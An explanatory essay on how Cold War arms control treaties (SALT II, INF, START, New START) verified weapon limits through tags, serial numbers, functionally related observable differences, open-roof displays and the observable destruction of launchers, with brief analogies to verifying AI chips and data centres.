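*Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements* (Fetter and Garwin, 1989) sets out the general principle behind such schemes. The parties make exactly as many tags as the treaty allows weapons and attach one to each weapon. The limit then becomes a ban on untagged weapons, so sighting a single untagged weapon can expose a violation, just as sighting any weapon can when the declared number is zero.

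In their example of inspections without tags, inspectors find 30 missiles at one site in January, 40 at another in June and 50 at a third in December. The owner may have moved missiles between visits, so the inspectors cannot add up these figures to determine whether the country ever exceeded its limit. If every legal missile has a tag, they can judge each missile separately and need to check only a sample.

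Suppose a share f of the missiles that inspectors can check are illegal, and each check picks a missile at random. The chance that n checks all pick legal missiles is (1 - f)^n, so the chance of finding at least one illegal missile is 1 - (1 - f)^n. If 5 percent of the missiles are illegal and inspectors make 30 checks, their chance of finding at least one is 1 - 0.95^30, or about 79 percent.

| Illegal share | 10 checks | 30 checks | 60 checks |
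|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 10% | 26% | 45% |
| 5 percent | 40% | 79% | 95% |
| 10 percent | 65% | 96% | over 99% |

The formula allows for inspectors picking the same missile twice. If they instead check 30 different missiles out of 200, ten of which are illegal, their chance of finding at least one illegal missile rises slightly, to 81 percent. Apart from this small effect, the size of the force hardly matters, which helps an inspectorate that can make only a few visits a year.

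All these figures assume that the illegal missiles are among those the inspectors might pick. If the owner keeps them all at an undeclared site, f is zero at every place the inspectors visit, and no number of checks will find one. If the owner hides only four out of five, an illegal share of 5 percent still falls to about 1 percent at the inspected sites, and 30 checks will find an illegal missile only about a quarter of the time.

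Fetter and Garwin also considered missiles hidden in a large deployment area. They supposed that a country had put 100 untagged missiles there, that each inspection covered 1 percent of the area, and that inspectors had a 20 percent chance of finding each missile in the part they searched. With four inspections a year, inspectors would have an 80 percent chance of finding at least one untagged missile within two years, regardless of how many missiles the treaty allowed.

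Fetter and Garwin did not expect inspectors to catch many cheats by checking tags. The host controls access to the evidence, and a host with an untagged missile would invent a reason to delay the visit rather than let inspectors find it. The other government would then have only a suspicious refusal as evidence. They worried that, once a tagging treaty existed, the rest of the world might accept only an untagged missile as proof. Even so, a cheat would have to keep untagged missiles away from every inspected repair shop and test range, and would need a second, secret set of facilities to maintain them.

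### Numbers that an owner could copy

The sampling arithmetic also works only if inspectors recognise an illegal missile when they check it. They might not with START's identifiers, because the owner applied the numbers and could put the same number on two missiles. Any scheme that relies on the maker's own markings has this problem, including one based on the serial numbers of AI chips.

Fetter and Garwin (1990), in *Tags*, estimated how much copied serial numbers would matter for a planned treaty on conventional forces in Europe. They imagined an army with 20,000 permitted tanks at 50 sites. It adds 2,000 more tanks with copied numbers and never keeps two tanks with the same number at one site. Each week, inspectors visit two sites chosen at random and read a tenth of the numbers at each. The chance that a week's readings include a matching pair is about 1.4 percent, so the inspectors need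 about a year to reach an even chance of catching the army. If the tags were impossible to copy, a visit to one site would give them a 98 percent chance, because each of the 40 tanks they checked would have a one-in-eleven chance of lacking a valid tag.

The estimate for painted numbers is somewhat pessimistic because it compares only readings from the same week. Inspectors who kept all their readings would reach an even chance in about five weeks. But the same number at two sites in different weeks might mean that a tank had moved. Under START, that excuse was much weaker for missiles, because the owner had to report the number of each missile it transferred. If inspectors found a missile that the data base placed elsewhere, and no notice of a move arrived in time, they did not need to find the other missile. To get a copy past them, the owner had to show it at the right base and keep the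 original out of sight.

### Tags that resist tampering

Thomas Garwin wrote about tagging in a 1980 report sponsored by the Office of Technology Assessment. By 1990, according to Fetter and Garwin, the American weapons laboratory Sandia had developed a "glint" tag, made by covering a serial number with glitter paint. The flakes settle at random angles. An inspector lights the patch from several directions and uses a camera and computer to compare the reflections with the original record. The missile's owner can be allowed to study the pattern, because knowing it does not help much with positioning thousands of flakes the same way on another missile.

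An electronic tag would have relied on secrets instead. In Fetter and Garwin's simplest design, the tag stores a series of secret numbers, sends one at each reading and then erases it. Even if the owner recorded the whole exchange, they would not learn the next number.

A tag also has to stay on the object that matters. Fetter and Garwin give the example of a tank with a permanent tag on its fender. The owner can unbolt the fender and use it to cover the movement of one tank after another into a hidden warehouse. A tag on the turret works better, because a tank without a turret is of little use. Missiles are harder to tag, since a tag on the missile's skin would disturb the airflow, while a tag on the canister would let the owner change what is inside. Fetter and Garwin suggested wrapping the canister in a mesh made from a single optical fibre, so that cutting it would interrupt a beam of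 light and leave a record. START's paired numbers were a much cheaper but much less secure way to address the same problem.

One proposal would have used tags to check satellite photographs. A tag with a navigation system would record its own movements. If a satellite photographed a missile on a highway, the monitoring side could later ask for the record and see whether a tagged missile had been there at that moment. START's identifiers did not allow this check because satellite photographs did not show the numbers.

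The START negotiators probably settled for production numbers because each government could apply them without letting the other attach anything to a nuclear missile. A foreign device might collect secrets or, if it transmitted, help an attacker find the missile. Fetter and Garwin thought engineers could solve these problems, but they called tags "a gimmick" that would help only where verification was the obstacle to a treaty. They expected a treaty with tags to be much harder to negotiate, especially if the tags were electronic. START also had monitors at the Soviet assembly plants, so copied numbers would have done little for a government without a secret source of missiles.

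Objections to attached tags continued after the Cold War. *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions*, by researchers at Sandia and Princeton, revisits the "Buddy Tag", which Sandia first proposed in the early 1990s, as a way to account for individual warheads under a future treaty. The tag stays separate from the warhead because a host might refuse an attached one for reasons of safety and secrecy. At a short-notice inspection, the host has to produce one tag for each warhead.

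### New START's wider numbering

New START kept the plain serial numbers and extended them to every ICBM, SLBM and heavy bomber. The official American *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that each side again chose its own method and the size of its numbers, because a procedure that suited one might be inefficient for the other. The United States planned to use the tail numbers already painted on its bombers.

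Inspectors could not read the serial number on a missile inside a silo or submarine tube, so the owner had to repeat it on or near the launcher. The owner also had to copy it onto the outside of any canister or loading tube that held a missile. An inspector at a silo therefore usually read the owner's copy and had to trust that it matched the missile below.

The wider numbering suited New START's counting rules. START had counted even an empty silo as holding a missile, but under New START a missile stopped counting as deployed when a crew lifted it out for maintenance, and the owner had five days to report the change. Individual numbers made it easier to follow missiles as they moved in and out of the count.

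New START, however, had no permanent monitors at missile plants such as Votkinsk to read the serial numbers as missiles left. Russia had to announce a solid-fuel missile's departure 48 hours in advance, which gave American satellites a chance to watch for it, but an inspector would see its serial number only if the United States later chose to visit the place where that missile was.

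## How were weapons designed to be told apart from above?

Serial numbers are legible only up close, so a satellite cannot use them to tell apart two aircraft of the same shape. This became a problem for SALT II in the late 1970s because the United States planned to arm some of its B-52 bombers with long-range cruise missiles, and the negotiators meant to place those bombers under a stricter limit than the rest.

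At a closed hearing in November 1977, Senator John Glenn asked Secretary of State Cyrus Vance how either government would know which of the other's bombers could carry the missiles, since "they look the same as any other". Vance suggested that the two sides could designate them. Glenn asked again how anyone would tell them apart, and the executive branch deleted Vance's reply from the transcript published in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978).

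The treaty signed nineteen months later contained an answer, the functionally related observable difference (FROD).

### Differences tied to function

The agreed statements and common understandings attached to SALT II define functionally related observable differences (FRODs) as differences in an airplane's observable features that indicate whether it can perform a particular mission (printed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, 1979). The three missions are those of a heavy bomber, a bomber equipped for cruise missiles with a range over 600 kilometres, and a bomber equipped for long-range ballistic missiles. The differences had to be verifiable by national technical means, and the parties could take "cooperative measures" to make them easier to verify.

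The definition mattered because SALT II counted every aircraft of a heavy bomber type as a heavy bomber, even if it served as a tanker, unless it had FRODs indicating that it could not do a bomber's job. An owner who wanted an aircraft left out of the total had to make it visibly different, so the monitoring side did not have to prove what the aircraft was for.

The parties made one large exception for the four bomber types named in the treaty, the American B-52 and B-1 and the Soviet Bear and Bison. Aircraft of these types that did not carry long-range cruise missiles needed only "externally observable differences" from those that did, and these differences could be unrelated to what the aircraft could do. The exception did not apply to telling bombers from non-bombers, so a Bison tanker still needed true FRODs.

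To see why the link to function matters, suppose a country turns a bomber into a tanker by removing the bomb racks, filling the bay with fuel tanks and plating over the doors. Satellite images would show that the doors are gone, and without doors the aircraft cannot drop bombs. To make it a bomber again, mechanics would have to cut open the belly and refit the bay. One depot refitting four aircraft a month would need about eight months to restore 31 of them, and throughout that time satellites could photograph aircraft entering with one shape and leaving with another.

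Suppose the country paints a white stripe on its tankers instead. The stripe is just as visible, but it doesn't affect an aircraft's ability to drop bombs, so a crew could disguise a whole squadron of bombers overnight by painting stripes on them. If the stripe marked bombers, cheating would be even easier, because the owner could just leave it off.

An owner can fake a functional difference too. For example, the owner might cover working doors with a thin false panel, which might look like solid plating from orbit. But the owner would have to keep the aircraft from ever being seen without the panel, including when crews loaded the aircraft or practised with it.

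A stripe still has some value because it commits the owner to a claim about which aircraft carry cruise missiles. A satellite photograph of an unmarked aircraft with cruise missiles under its wings would contradict that claim, just as a photograph of a seventh launcher would contradict a declaration of six. But the monitoring side needs luck to get that photograph, whereas a missing bomb bay is visible on every clear pass.

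### Bisons and Bears

The 31 Bison tankers equalled a fifth of the 156 heavy bombers that the Soviet Union declared in 1979, so it mattered whether they counted. The Soviet promise to give them FRODs did not specify which feature to use.

The same principle applied to bombers that either side converted later. The parties left the detailed procedures to the Standing Consultative Commission, but agreed that they would remove a converted bomber from the totals only on the basis of FRODs. This gave each side a good reason to make its conversions thorough and visible.

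The Bear was more complicated because the Soviet Union used the airframe for several jobs. The parties agreed to consider the Tupolev-142, an anti-submarine aircraft closely related to the Bear bomber, a different type as long as it kept its anti-submarine configuration. It therefore needed no FRODs, and the Soviet Union could keep improving it for hunting submarines. Reconnaissance Bears had no such exemption, and under the general rule they counted as bombers unless they had FRODs.

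Exempting an aircraft by name is cheaper than rebuilding it but makes more work for analysts. They had to know the Tupolev-142 well enough to recognise it and to notice if a later version stopped looking like an anti-submarine aircraft. The negotiators seem to have been uneasy about the exemption, since they added that it set no precedent for other aircraft.

### The fairing on the B-52G

The best-known distinguishing feature of the period is a small fairing on the B-52G. According to the aviation history site AirVectors, the B-52Gs that carried cruise missiles had "strakelets", short extensions of the wing's leading edge where it meets the fuselage, so that the aircraft could be recognised under SALT II. Evidence from 1982 supports this account. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed the B-52 programme that year and advised the Defense Department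 not to install strakelets on any of the later B-52Hs until it was satisfied that they were necessary.

The strakelet was an externally observable difference, which SALT II allowed for existing bomber types. It was probably not a FROD under the treaty's definition. Nothing suggests that an aircraft needed a strakelet to carry cruise missiles, and GAO treated it as optional on the B-52H, which was to carry the same missiles.

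The B-52Gs needed such a mark because only some of them would carry the missiles. According to GAO's *Opportunities to Reduce the Cost of Some B-52 Modifications* (1982), the Air Force cut the number it planned to convert from 172 to 105 in October 1981. That left 67 ordinary B-52Gs. Without a visible difference between the two groups, all 172 would have counted under the ceiling for cruise missile bombers and missiles with several warheads. The Air Force planned to convert every B-52H, so the B-52Hs needed a visible difference only until the last one was converted.

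The mark was on the aircraft that carried missiles, so a government could have cheated by arming an unmarked one. This would have been risky with a B-52G, which carried its twelve cruise missiles on pylons under the wings, where a satellite might see them. A B-52H could carry eight more on a rotary launcher inside the bomb bay, where a satellite could not see them.

By 23 August 1986, 98 B-52Gs had completed the modification, according to the Federation of American Scientists. That November the Air Force delivered its 131st B-52 equipped to carry cruise missiles to Carswell Air Force Base in Texas. SALT II limited the combined total of these bombers and launchers for missiles with MIRVs to 1,320. Time reported that the United States had room for 130 of the bombers, which implies that it had 1,190 of the launchers. It could have stayed within the limit by scrapping a Poseidon missile submarine,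 but President Reagan had decided to stop observing the treaty.

The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52* (1986) reports that the bomber had no cruise missiles aboard when it flew to Carswell, but it counted because it had the fittings to carry them. Days earlier, it had rolled out of its hangar at Kelly Air Force Base, where Soviet satellites could presumably have seen it. The Pentagon did not consider it deployed until it reached Carswell. But under Article VI of the treaty, a converted bomber counted from the moment it left the shop, so by that rule the United States had passed the ceiling before the flight. The treaty's rule is easier to verify because it refers to an event in the open.

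### Counting by type

Distinguishing features were a way to avoid SALT II's harsher default rule, which counted every weapon of a type as having the greatest capability the other side had seen in any weapon of that type.

Under the type rule for missiles, if a party flight-tested a missile with two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles, every missile of that type counted as having MIRVs, even if the party had also tested it with one reentry vehicle. If a launcher contained or launched such a missile, every launcher of that type counted as a MIRV launcher, except test and training launchers. Flight tests also determined how many warheads a treaty would attribute to a missile, but the type rule depended only on whether there was more than one.

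Analysts no longer had to look inside individual silos. NTI's *SALT II* (1979) shows that the Soviet Union had also tested all four of its MIRVed missile types with a single reentry vehicle. One of these, the SS-19 ICBM, flew with up to six. Satellites could not have distinguished an SS-19 with one warhead from one with six when both were in closed silos.

The Soviet side resisted this rule in two missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. A declassified American intelligence estimate posted by The Black Vault reports that in October 1972 the fields had 120 launchers for the SS-11, an older missile without MIRVs, possibly aimed at Europe. Fred Iklé's *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, sent to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger in the autumn of 1976, puts the total at 180 launchers, all of the type that the Americans associated with the SS-19. Some held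 SS-11s and others SS-19s, but American intelligence had "no hard evidence on the mix".

The Soviet negotiators had just accepted most of the American position. They agreed to count every launcher for the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 as a MIRV launcher, but wanted these two fields treated as a special case. They said more of the launchers there held missiles without MIRVs than with them. Iklé thought this was a major step forward, partly because it confined the problem of SS-11s in SS-19 launchers to two places.

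The Americans had good reason to hold out. If the same kind of launcher could hold either missile, the Soviet Union could declare that a silo held an SS-11 and later load an SS-19 without changing anything a satellite could see. An exemption for two fields would also have left 180 silos where American analysts could not check Soviet claims about MIRVs.

The Soviet Union eventually conceded, and SALT II counted every launcher in both areas as a MIRV launcher. The figure of 180 launchers comes from Iklé's memorandum; the treaty text gives no number.

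The 180 launchers took up 22 percent of the 820 that SALT II allowed each side for ICBMs with MIRVs. If the Soviet statement of 1976 was true, at least 91 of them held missiles without MIRVs. If the mix had not changed by 1979, the concession used up at least 91 places under the ceiling, about 11 percent of the Soviet allowance, for warheads the Soviet Union had not deployed. A type rule is easy to verify because it ignores real differences that the monitoring side cannot see, but the owner can lose part of its allowance as a result.

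The negotiators gave owners a way to avoid that penalty in future. If either side built or converted launchers after the treaty took effect, or significantly changed their visible structure, it had to make those for missiles with MIRVs distinguishable by external design features from those for missiles without. The same applied to missile submarines. Programmes already under way were exempt, probably because rebuilding a half-finished silo would have been expensive and the type rule already covered such silos.

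Sometimes there was no visible difference to rely on, so the United States asked for a ban. The SS-16, a Soviet ICBM, appeared to share several components with the SS-20, a shorter-range missile that SALT II did not limit. At the 1977 hearing, Glenn had pointed out that adding a third stage could turn an SS-20 into an SS-16. According to The Aerospace Corporation's *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2021), the United States sought the ban because deployments of the two would have been very difficult to tell apart. The Soviet Union agreed not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16, and not to make its third stage, its reentry vehicle or the device for aiming that vehicle. When only one of two similar weapons is legal, analysts still have to watch for the banned parts, but they don't have to sort hundreds of launchers into two groups.

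### What START changed

START applied the idea of distinguishing features to more kinds of weapon and no longer required the features to meet the FROD definition. Each side chose the features that would separate one version of its own weapons from another, then demonstrated them at exhibitions so that the other side's inspectors learned what to look for.

This made redesign cheaper. The owner could choose a feature that suited its aircraft, even one too small for a satellite to see, as long as inspectors could find it. But less could then be checked by satellite. SALT II had no inspectors, so every difference had to be visible from above, whereas START could leave some differences for inspectors to check during visits.

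The B-1 bomber's distinguishing features included covers over the joints where pylons for cruise missiles would attach. They were meant to show that the B-1 did not have long-range nuclear cruise missiles, which mattered because START attributed one warhead to each bomber without them but ten to each of the first 150 American bombers with them. The covers were closely related to function, since a crew cannot hang a pylon from a covered joint, but they were far too small to be much use for satellite verification.

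The joint covers on B-1 bombers could be replaced, which led to a dispute. The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission took up the issue in March 2004. It represented the five parties to START, which were the United States and the Soviet Union's successors, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. Under the settlement in the Defense Department's *Unclassified Attachments to U.S. Opening Plenary Statement for JCIC-XXVI* (2004), the United States had 30 days to send the other parties a schedule for inspecting all the B-1s present at each B-1 base.

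START relied on differences that were easier to see for mobile missiles, which satellites had more trouble following. New mobile launchers had to be distinguishable so that a party could not pass off a new weapon as an old one. At closed rail garrisons, other railcars had to differ visibly in size from those for missile launchers. Size suits satellite verification because an analyst can measure a railcar's length from its outline even when its doors and fittings are blurred. Size is also hard to change, since a railcar too short for an SS-24 would have to be replaced with a longer one to carry the missile.

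The main objection to all these features is that an owner who added them could remove them. The objection is weaker when removal takes more work. A cover can come off during routine maintenance and a strakelet during a longer stay in the hangar, but altering a silo or submarine would need major construction that satellites could probably see. Even a difference that took months to reverse would not prevent a government from rearming, but it would give the other side time to notice.

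### Cruise missiles

Distinguishing features worked worst for cruise missiles themselves. An analyst cannot reliably tell a cruise missile's range or warhead type from its exterior, its test flights or its launcher. The outer shape does not show how much of the body holds fuel, and the owner can end a test long before the tank is empty. A missile with a nuclear warhead may look the same as one with a conventional warhead, just as a data centre that trains AI models may look the same from above as one that does not.

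SALT II defined a cruise missile's range as the greatest distance it could fly in its standard design mode before running out of fuel, measured along the Earth's surface. Once a party had flown one beyond 600 kilometres, every missile of that type counted as long-range. A shorter-range missile could avoid being counted only if external design features distinguished it from the long-range types. But a missile that had never flown beyond 600 kilometres might still be able to, and the other side would have little besides its own estimate of the fuel load to judge by.

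At the 1977 hearing, Senator Clifford Case asked whether the limits would apply to conventional cruise missiles as well as nuclear ones. Vance's answer is also deleted from the transcript, but the treaty's definition covers any cruise missile that delivers a weapon, without mentioning nuclear warheads. Analysts therefore did not have to tell the two apart, but the treaty also restricted conventional missiles that neither side had set out to limit. Unarmed pilotless aircraft were exempt if they looked different from cruise missiles, and the parties promised not to convert long-range cruise missiles into unarmed pilotless aircraft or the reverse.

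For air-launched missiles, the parties mostly counted the bombers that carried them. A B-52 is about as easy to photograph as any strategic weapon, and treaty rules limited how many missiles each bomber could carry. No existing type of bomber could be equipped for more than 20 long-range cruise missiles, and each side's cruise missile bombers could not average more than 28. For the average, each bomber counted as carrying the largest number for which any bomber of its type was equipped.

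Either side could still have put the missiles on other aircraft, such as large transports. Satellites would have struggled to tell an armed transport from an ordinary one, so SALT II prohibited flight-testing long-range cruise missiles from aircraft other than bombers. As an exception, each side could equip up to 16 airplanes for such testing. These needed FRODs to distinguish them from similar aircraft that could not carry the missiles, except for older test aircraft that the side retired from such work within six months. The parties could replace a test airplane only if it was destroyed or dismantled, or if they converted it under agreed procedures.

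Missiles launched from ships, submarines and trucks had no comparable carrier to count. A protocol to SALT II would have banned the deployment of long-range ones until the end of 1981 but allowed tests, and it set no limit after that. Vance told the senators that the main verification problems were in the matters the protocol covered, and that a treaty with some unverifiable elements might still be better than none.

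The executive branch had weighed this trade in its February 1978 report to Congress, printed with the hearing, which gives cruise missile limits as "a prime example" of a provision whose advantages to the United States might outweigh the difficulty of verifying it. Senator Dick Clark understood that the Soviet Union was not developing such missiles, so the freedom to deploy them was worth more to the Americans, who were therefore willing to accept rules that neither side could check very well. The argument depended on the Soviet Union staying behind, and by the time of START both sides had long-range cruise missiles at sea that satellites could not count.

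Differences that help a treaty partner tell weapons apart may mean little to anyone else. Some B-52Hs can now deliver nuclear weapons while others can deliver only conventional ones, and countries that host the bombers have an interest in knowing which kind has landed. The Nautilus Institute (2024) found no systematic and transparent public information on where the United States sends its nuclear-capable aircraft.

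## How did opening garage roofs and leaving silos uncovered work?

A visible difference between two weapons helps only when both are in view, and crews kept road-mobile missiles in garages. START allowed this because its ban on concealment exempted "cover or concealment practices at ICBM bases and deployment areas" and environmental shelters, which protect weapons from the weather. A crew could park a launcher under a roof, a net or trees, as long as it stayed at its base or in the surrounding deployment area. The ban still applied at test ranges.

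The INF Treaty had a narrower exception, which allowed only concealment associated with "normal training, maintenance and operations" inside a deployment area. START sets no such condition for missile bases, perhaps because requiring launchers to stay in the open all year would have defeated the main purpose of making them mobile.

The negotiators therefore set tight rules on where launchers could be based and gave each side the right to request a short display, so that satellites could occasionally count the launchers.

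### Small areas and counted garages

START confined road-mobile launchers to restricted areas of no more than five square kilometres each, equivalent to a square about 2.2 kilometres on a side. A satellite could plausibly photograph a whole area at once, so a launcher would have no time to drive from one picture into the next. The areas could not overlap, and each could hold only one type of missile.

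The limit on garages was useful even with the roofs shut. Suppose a country declares nine launchers in an area and builds nine garages, each with room for one. An analyst can count the garages on any clear day and know that they hold at most nine launchers. But the analyst can't tell whether the closed garages hold nine launchers, or four launchers and some trucks.

Each restricted area lay inside a much larger deployment area, where launchers could train without notice. START allowed only one base for road-mobile missiles in each deployment area. According to the official American analysis hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, neither side intended to have more than one, and the rule was the simplest way to avoid questions about which base a launcher belonged to. The rule also made displays more useful, because a launcher photographed in a forest had to come from the local base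 unless its owner had announced a transfer. Analysts who knew how many launchers were at the base at that moment could add the one in the forest to the total.

### The precedent in the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty had already provided for such displays. *Treaty on Elimination of Intermediate-Range and Shorter-Range Missiles Between USA and USSR* (1987) allowed each side to make six requests per calendar year, for one base at a time. Within six hours of receiving a request, the other side had to open the roof of every launcher garage at the base and bring the launchers completely outside with their missiles on them. It had to leave them there, uncovered, until twelve hours after it received the request.

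The INF Treaty eliminated ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, but the display rule applied to bases for longer-range road-mobile ballistic missiles, which the treaty did not ban. In practice, this meant bases for the Soviet SS-25. The White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message from the President of the United States* (1988) explains that the United States wanted to be sure the Soviet Union was not keeping banned SS-20s at SS-25 bases, which American inspectors could not visit. The two missiles had first stages that looked alike from outside, and the same plant at Votkinsk had assembled both.

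Until the Soviet Union destroyed its SS-20s, it could keep them only in declared deployment areas, at declared support facilities or in transit between them. None were allowed at SS-25 bases, so one clear picture of an SS-20 there would have shown a breach. Analysts looking at an SS-25 base therefore had to be able to recognise an SS-20, but did not need to count the SS-25s.

The display rule exempted former INF missile bases that now held longer-range missiles. The negotiators probably saw no need for displays at these bases, because another article gave inspectors the right to visit them.

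The right to request displays would end when a START treaty entered into force, or after three years at the latest. The three years ran out on 1 June 1991, by which time the last SS-20s had to be gone. START did not enter into force until December 1994, so for three and a half years neither treaty entitled the United States to see inside an SS-25 garage.

### What START required

START's Article XII revived the displays and extended them to missile trains and bombers. The treaty text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists differs from the INF rule in several ways:

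| | INF Treaty | START |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Road-mobile ICBMs | Road-mobile ICBM launchers, missile trains, heavy bombers |
| Requests per side | 6 a year | 7 a year, with at most 2 for any one road-mobile base, train parking site or air base |
| Road-mobile launchers per request | All those at one base | Up to 10 percent of the country's total, all at one base |
| Display begins | Within 6 hours of the request | Within 12 hours of the request |
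| Display ends | 12 hours after the request | 18 hours after the request |
| Position of road-mobile launchers | Completely outside | Beside the garage or halfway out |

Under both treaties, satellites had at least six hours to take their pictures. START gave the owner twice as long to prepare. It also let the owner leave half of each launcher indoors, but this made little difference to the pictures because the roof above had to be open. According to the official analysis, a country therefore had to design its garages with roofs that could open.

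The 10 percent limit applied to the launchers based in the chosen areas, whether or not they were there that day. If one side used all seven requests on road-mobile launchers, it could see at most 70 percent of them in a year. It would then have none left for trains or bombers, because each request could cover only one of these three types.

#### Trains

START limited each side to seven rail garrisons, the fenced sections of track where missile trains were based. A garrison could have up to five parking sites, and no more sheds than it had declared trains. A request for an open display could name up to eight parking sites, but only two in any one garrison. The owner then had to pull each train out of its shed and leave it in the open within the garrison.

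Analysts could learn more from an empty parking site for missile trains than from an empty garage for road-mobile launchers, because a road-mobile launcher could leave for training without any notice. The owner had to announce when a missile train left on a routine journey and when it returned, and no more than half of the rail-mobile launchers could be on such journeys at once. If a train was missing without notice, the owner had probably broken the treaty.

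The rule for trains also contained a mistake. Article XII required the side requesting a display to identify each parking site by its designation in the agreed data base. The negotiators had removed those designations at the last minute, when they moved the sites' coordinates into a confidential agreement, and forgot to correct the article. In December 1991, the two sides agreed to put the designations back in the first data update after entry into force, according to the US State Department's *START Treaty JCIC Joint Statements*.

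#### Bombers

A request for bombers covered every heavy bomber and former heavy bomber at one air base. The owner had to move them out of their hangars, except any it could not readily move because of maintenance or operations. It had twelve hours from the request to identify the aircraft left inside. Analysts could then add the bombers in the open to those reported indoors and compare the total with the data base, but photographs could confirm only the bombers in the open.

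#### Cancelled and wasted requests

If something beyond the owner's control made a display impossible, the owner could cancel it by sending a notice, and the request did not count towards the other side's seven. Article XII gave the requesting side no similar protection. If cloud covered the base for the whole six hours, the request still counted, so a government that relied on ordinary photographs needed a good weather forecast before making one.

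A government also could not request a display at a facility it had chosen for inspection until its inspectors had left. If it requested the display first, it could not choose that facility for inspection until the display was over or cancelled.

The US State Department's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* (2002) lists display requests and cancellations among the notices that no party could publish, which helps explain why so little is publicly known about how often the parties used them. The list also includes requests to display "special purpose" submarines and a reply for use when the submarine was not in port. The parties could, however, release most notices about destroyed weapons after three months.

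### One request, from message to picture

Suppose a country has declared 200 road-mobile launchers, so one request can cover up to 20 of them. The other side chooses a base with 18 launchers, nine in each of two restricted areas.

A photographic satellite will pass over the base at 11:00 local time. The requesting government sends its message at 20:00 the day before. The owner must have the roofs open and the launchers out by 08:00 and keep them there until 14:00, so the satellite passes midway through the display.

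The owner now has twelve hours in which it knows where the other side will look. Article XII does not require the launchers to stay in place during that time. The requesting side can reduce this weakness by sending its message just after a satellite pass, so that it has a picture of the base and the nearby roads taken before the owner knew of the request.

The picture at 11:00 might show all 18 declared launchers beside their open garages. If another picture taken during the display shows a launcher in a forest 50 kilometres away, the base has at least 19, unless an announced transfer explains the extra one. Without a display, the launcher in the forest would not be evidence of an extra launcher, because it could have come from any of the closed garages.

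If the picture shows 13 launchers and five empty garages, the owner may still be complying, because the other five launchers could be training in the deployment area or undergoing maintenance. START set no limit on how many road-mobile launchers could be away on routine movements, so even 18 empty garages would have satisfied the rule. Analysts could search the deployment area for the missing five, but they would have to find six to show that the base had too many.

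A picture of ten launchers in one of the areas would contradict the declared number of nine unless a transfer notice explained the tenth. Eleven launchers would violate the treaty regardless of any transfer notices, because no restricted area could contain more than ten.

A closed roof or a launcher under a net would violate the display rules, but it would not show that the country had too many launchers. The country might also blame a jammed roof. The other side could take the matter to the joint commission, but would still not have the count it had asked for.

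None of these pictures needs to show whether a launcher is carrying a missile, since START counted empty and loaded launchers alike.

The display works less well at a larger base. If a base has 36 launchers in four areas of nine, a request can cover only two of the areas, because three would contain 27 launchers and exceed the limit of 20. A launcher in the forest might then have come from either of the areas whose roofs stayed shut. The requesting side could ask to see the other half on a later day, but the owner might move some launchers there in the meantime and show them twice. Satellites cannot read serial numbers, so the analysts might not notice. Article XII does not rule out sending both requests on the same day, which would expose the whole base at once but use up the year's allowance for that base.

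A government that kept too many launchers at a declared base would therefore have to be ready to move the extra ones out of sight within twelve hours, without a satellite detecting them on the road. It would not face this risk with launchers it never brought near a declared base.

### Destroying weapons in view

A display can show that weapons exist. Reductions need evidence that weapons have gone, and for silos START relied on satellites to provide it.

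The American analysis of the elimination rules, in *START I*, sets out the steps for destroying a silo. The owner notified the other side at least 30 days before starting. It then moved all missiles, missile containers and support equipment at least 1,000 metres from the silo so that they wouldn't confuse the analysts. The process officially began when the owner opened or removed the silo door, and the owner then had 180 days to finish.

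The owner could dig out the top of the silo to a depth of at least eight metres, or blow it up to a depth of at least six. It could fill any remaining shaft below, but only up to the bottom of the new hole. It could smooth the sides of the hole to make it safer for people nearby, but it had to leave the hole open for 90 days after the work ended. The silo counted as a launcher with a missile inside until the owner finished digging or blasting.

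The treaty gave the other side no right to inspect any of this because, according to the analysis, satellites could monitor the process. Cloud might hide a six-hour display, but it was very unlikely to cover a hole for 90 days. To use the site again, the owner would have had to rebuild the top of the silo at a location the other side already knew.

In a legally binding exchange of letters, the Soviet Union committed to eliminating at least 22 launchers for its heavy SS-18 missiles each year until it had cut their number from 308 to 154. It could not meet this obligation by converting silos for smaller missiles. Satellites would therefore have at least 154 eliminated silos to photograph over seven years.

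A hole proves that a launcher is gone, but the owner could still keep the missile as a spare.

#### Submarines and bombers

For submarines and bombers, the rules again called for large cuts that satellites could see:

| Weapon | What the owner had to do | Time allowed | Visible after completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile submarine, first method | Remove the whole missile section | 270 days | No extra period |
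| Missile submarine, second method | Remove the launch tubes and the hull around them | 180 days | 10 days from the completion notice |
| Heavy bomber | Cut off the tail, separate the wings and cut the fuselage in two | 60 days | 90 days, or until an inspection |

Removing a submarine's whole missile section left nothing to rebuild, but an owner that cut out only the tubes and the surrounding hull might keep some of the structural ribs or start rebuilding before anyone had checked. The extra ten days were meant to prevent this. The owner also had to cut the removed tubes in half and leave them in the open near the submarine until the work was finished.

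The owner had to sever a bomber's tail at a place that was "obviously not an assembly joint", since mechanics could reattach a tail unbolted at a joint. A bomber stopped counting as soon as its tail was off. The 60-day limit kept either side from building up a stock of aircraft that no longer counted but were still mostly intact.

Inspectors could also come at the start to confirm the bomber's type if it was equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles, because removing such a bomber lowered the owner's warhead count by eight or ten. They did not stay for the whole process, because it took too long to watch in person and satellites could follow it. If they had not watched the first cut, they could come to see the remains.

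When the two sides signed START, the United States had retired its B-52C, D, E and F bombers and was keeping them at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base for elimination. Retiring a bomber did not by itself remove it from the count.

#### Where satellites were not enough

START called for inspectors to watch the destruction of mobile missiles and their launchers. To eliminate a road-mobile launcher, the owner destroyed the mechanism that raises and fires the missile, and shortened the vehicle's chassis by at least 0.78 metres. A truck shortened by that much is much harder to recognise from orbit than a silo dug out to a depth of eight metres. The rules let the Soviet Union keep what was left of the vehicles because it wanted to reuse them in its economy.

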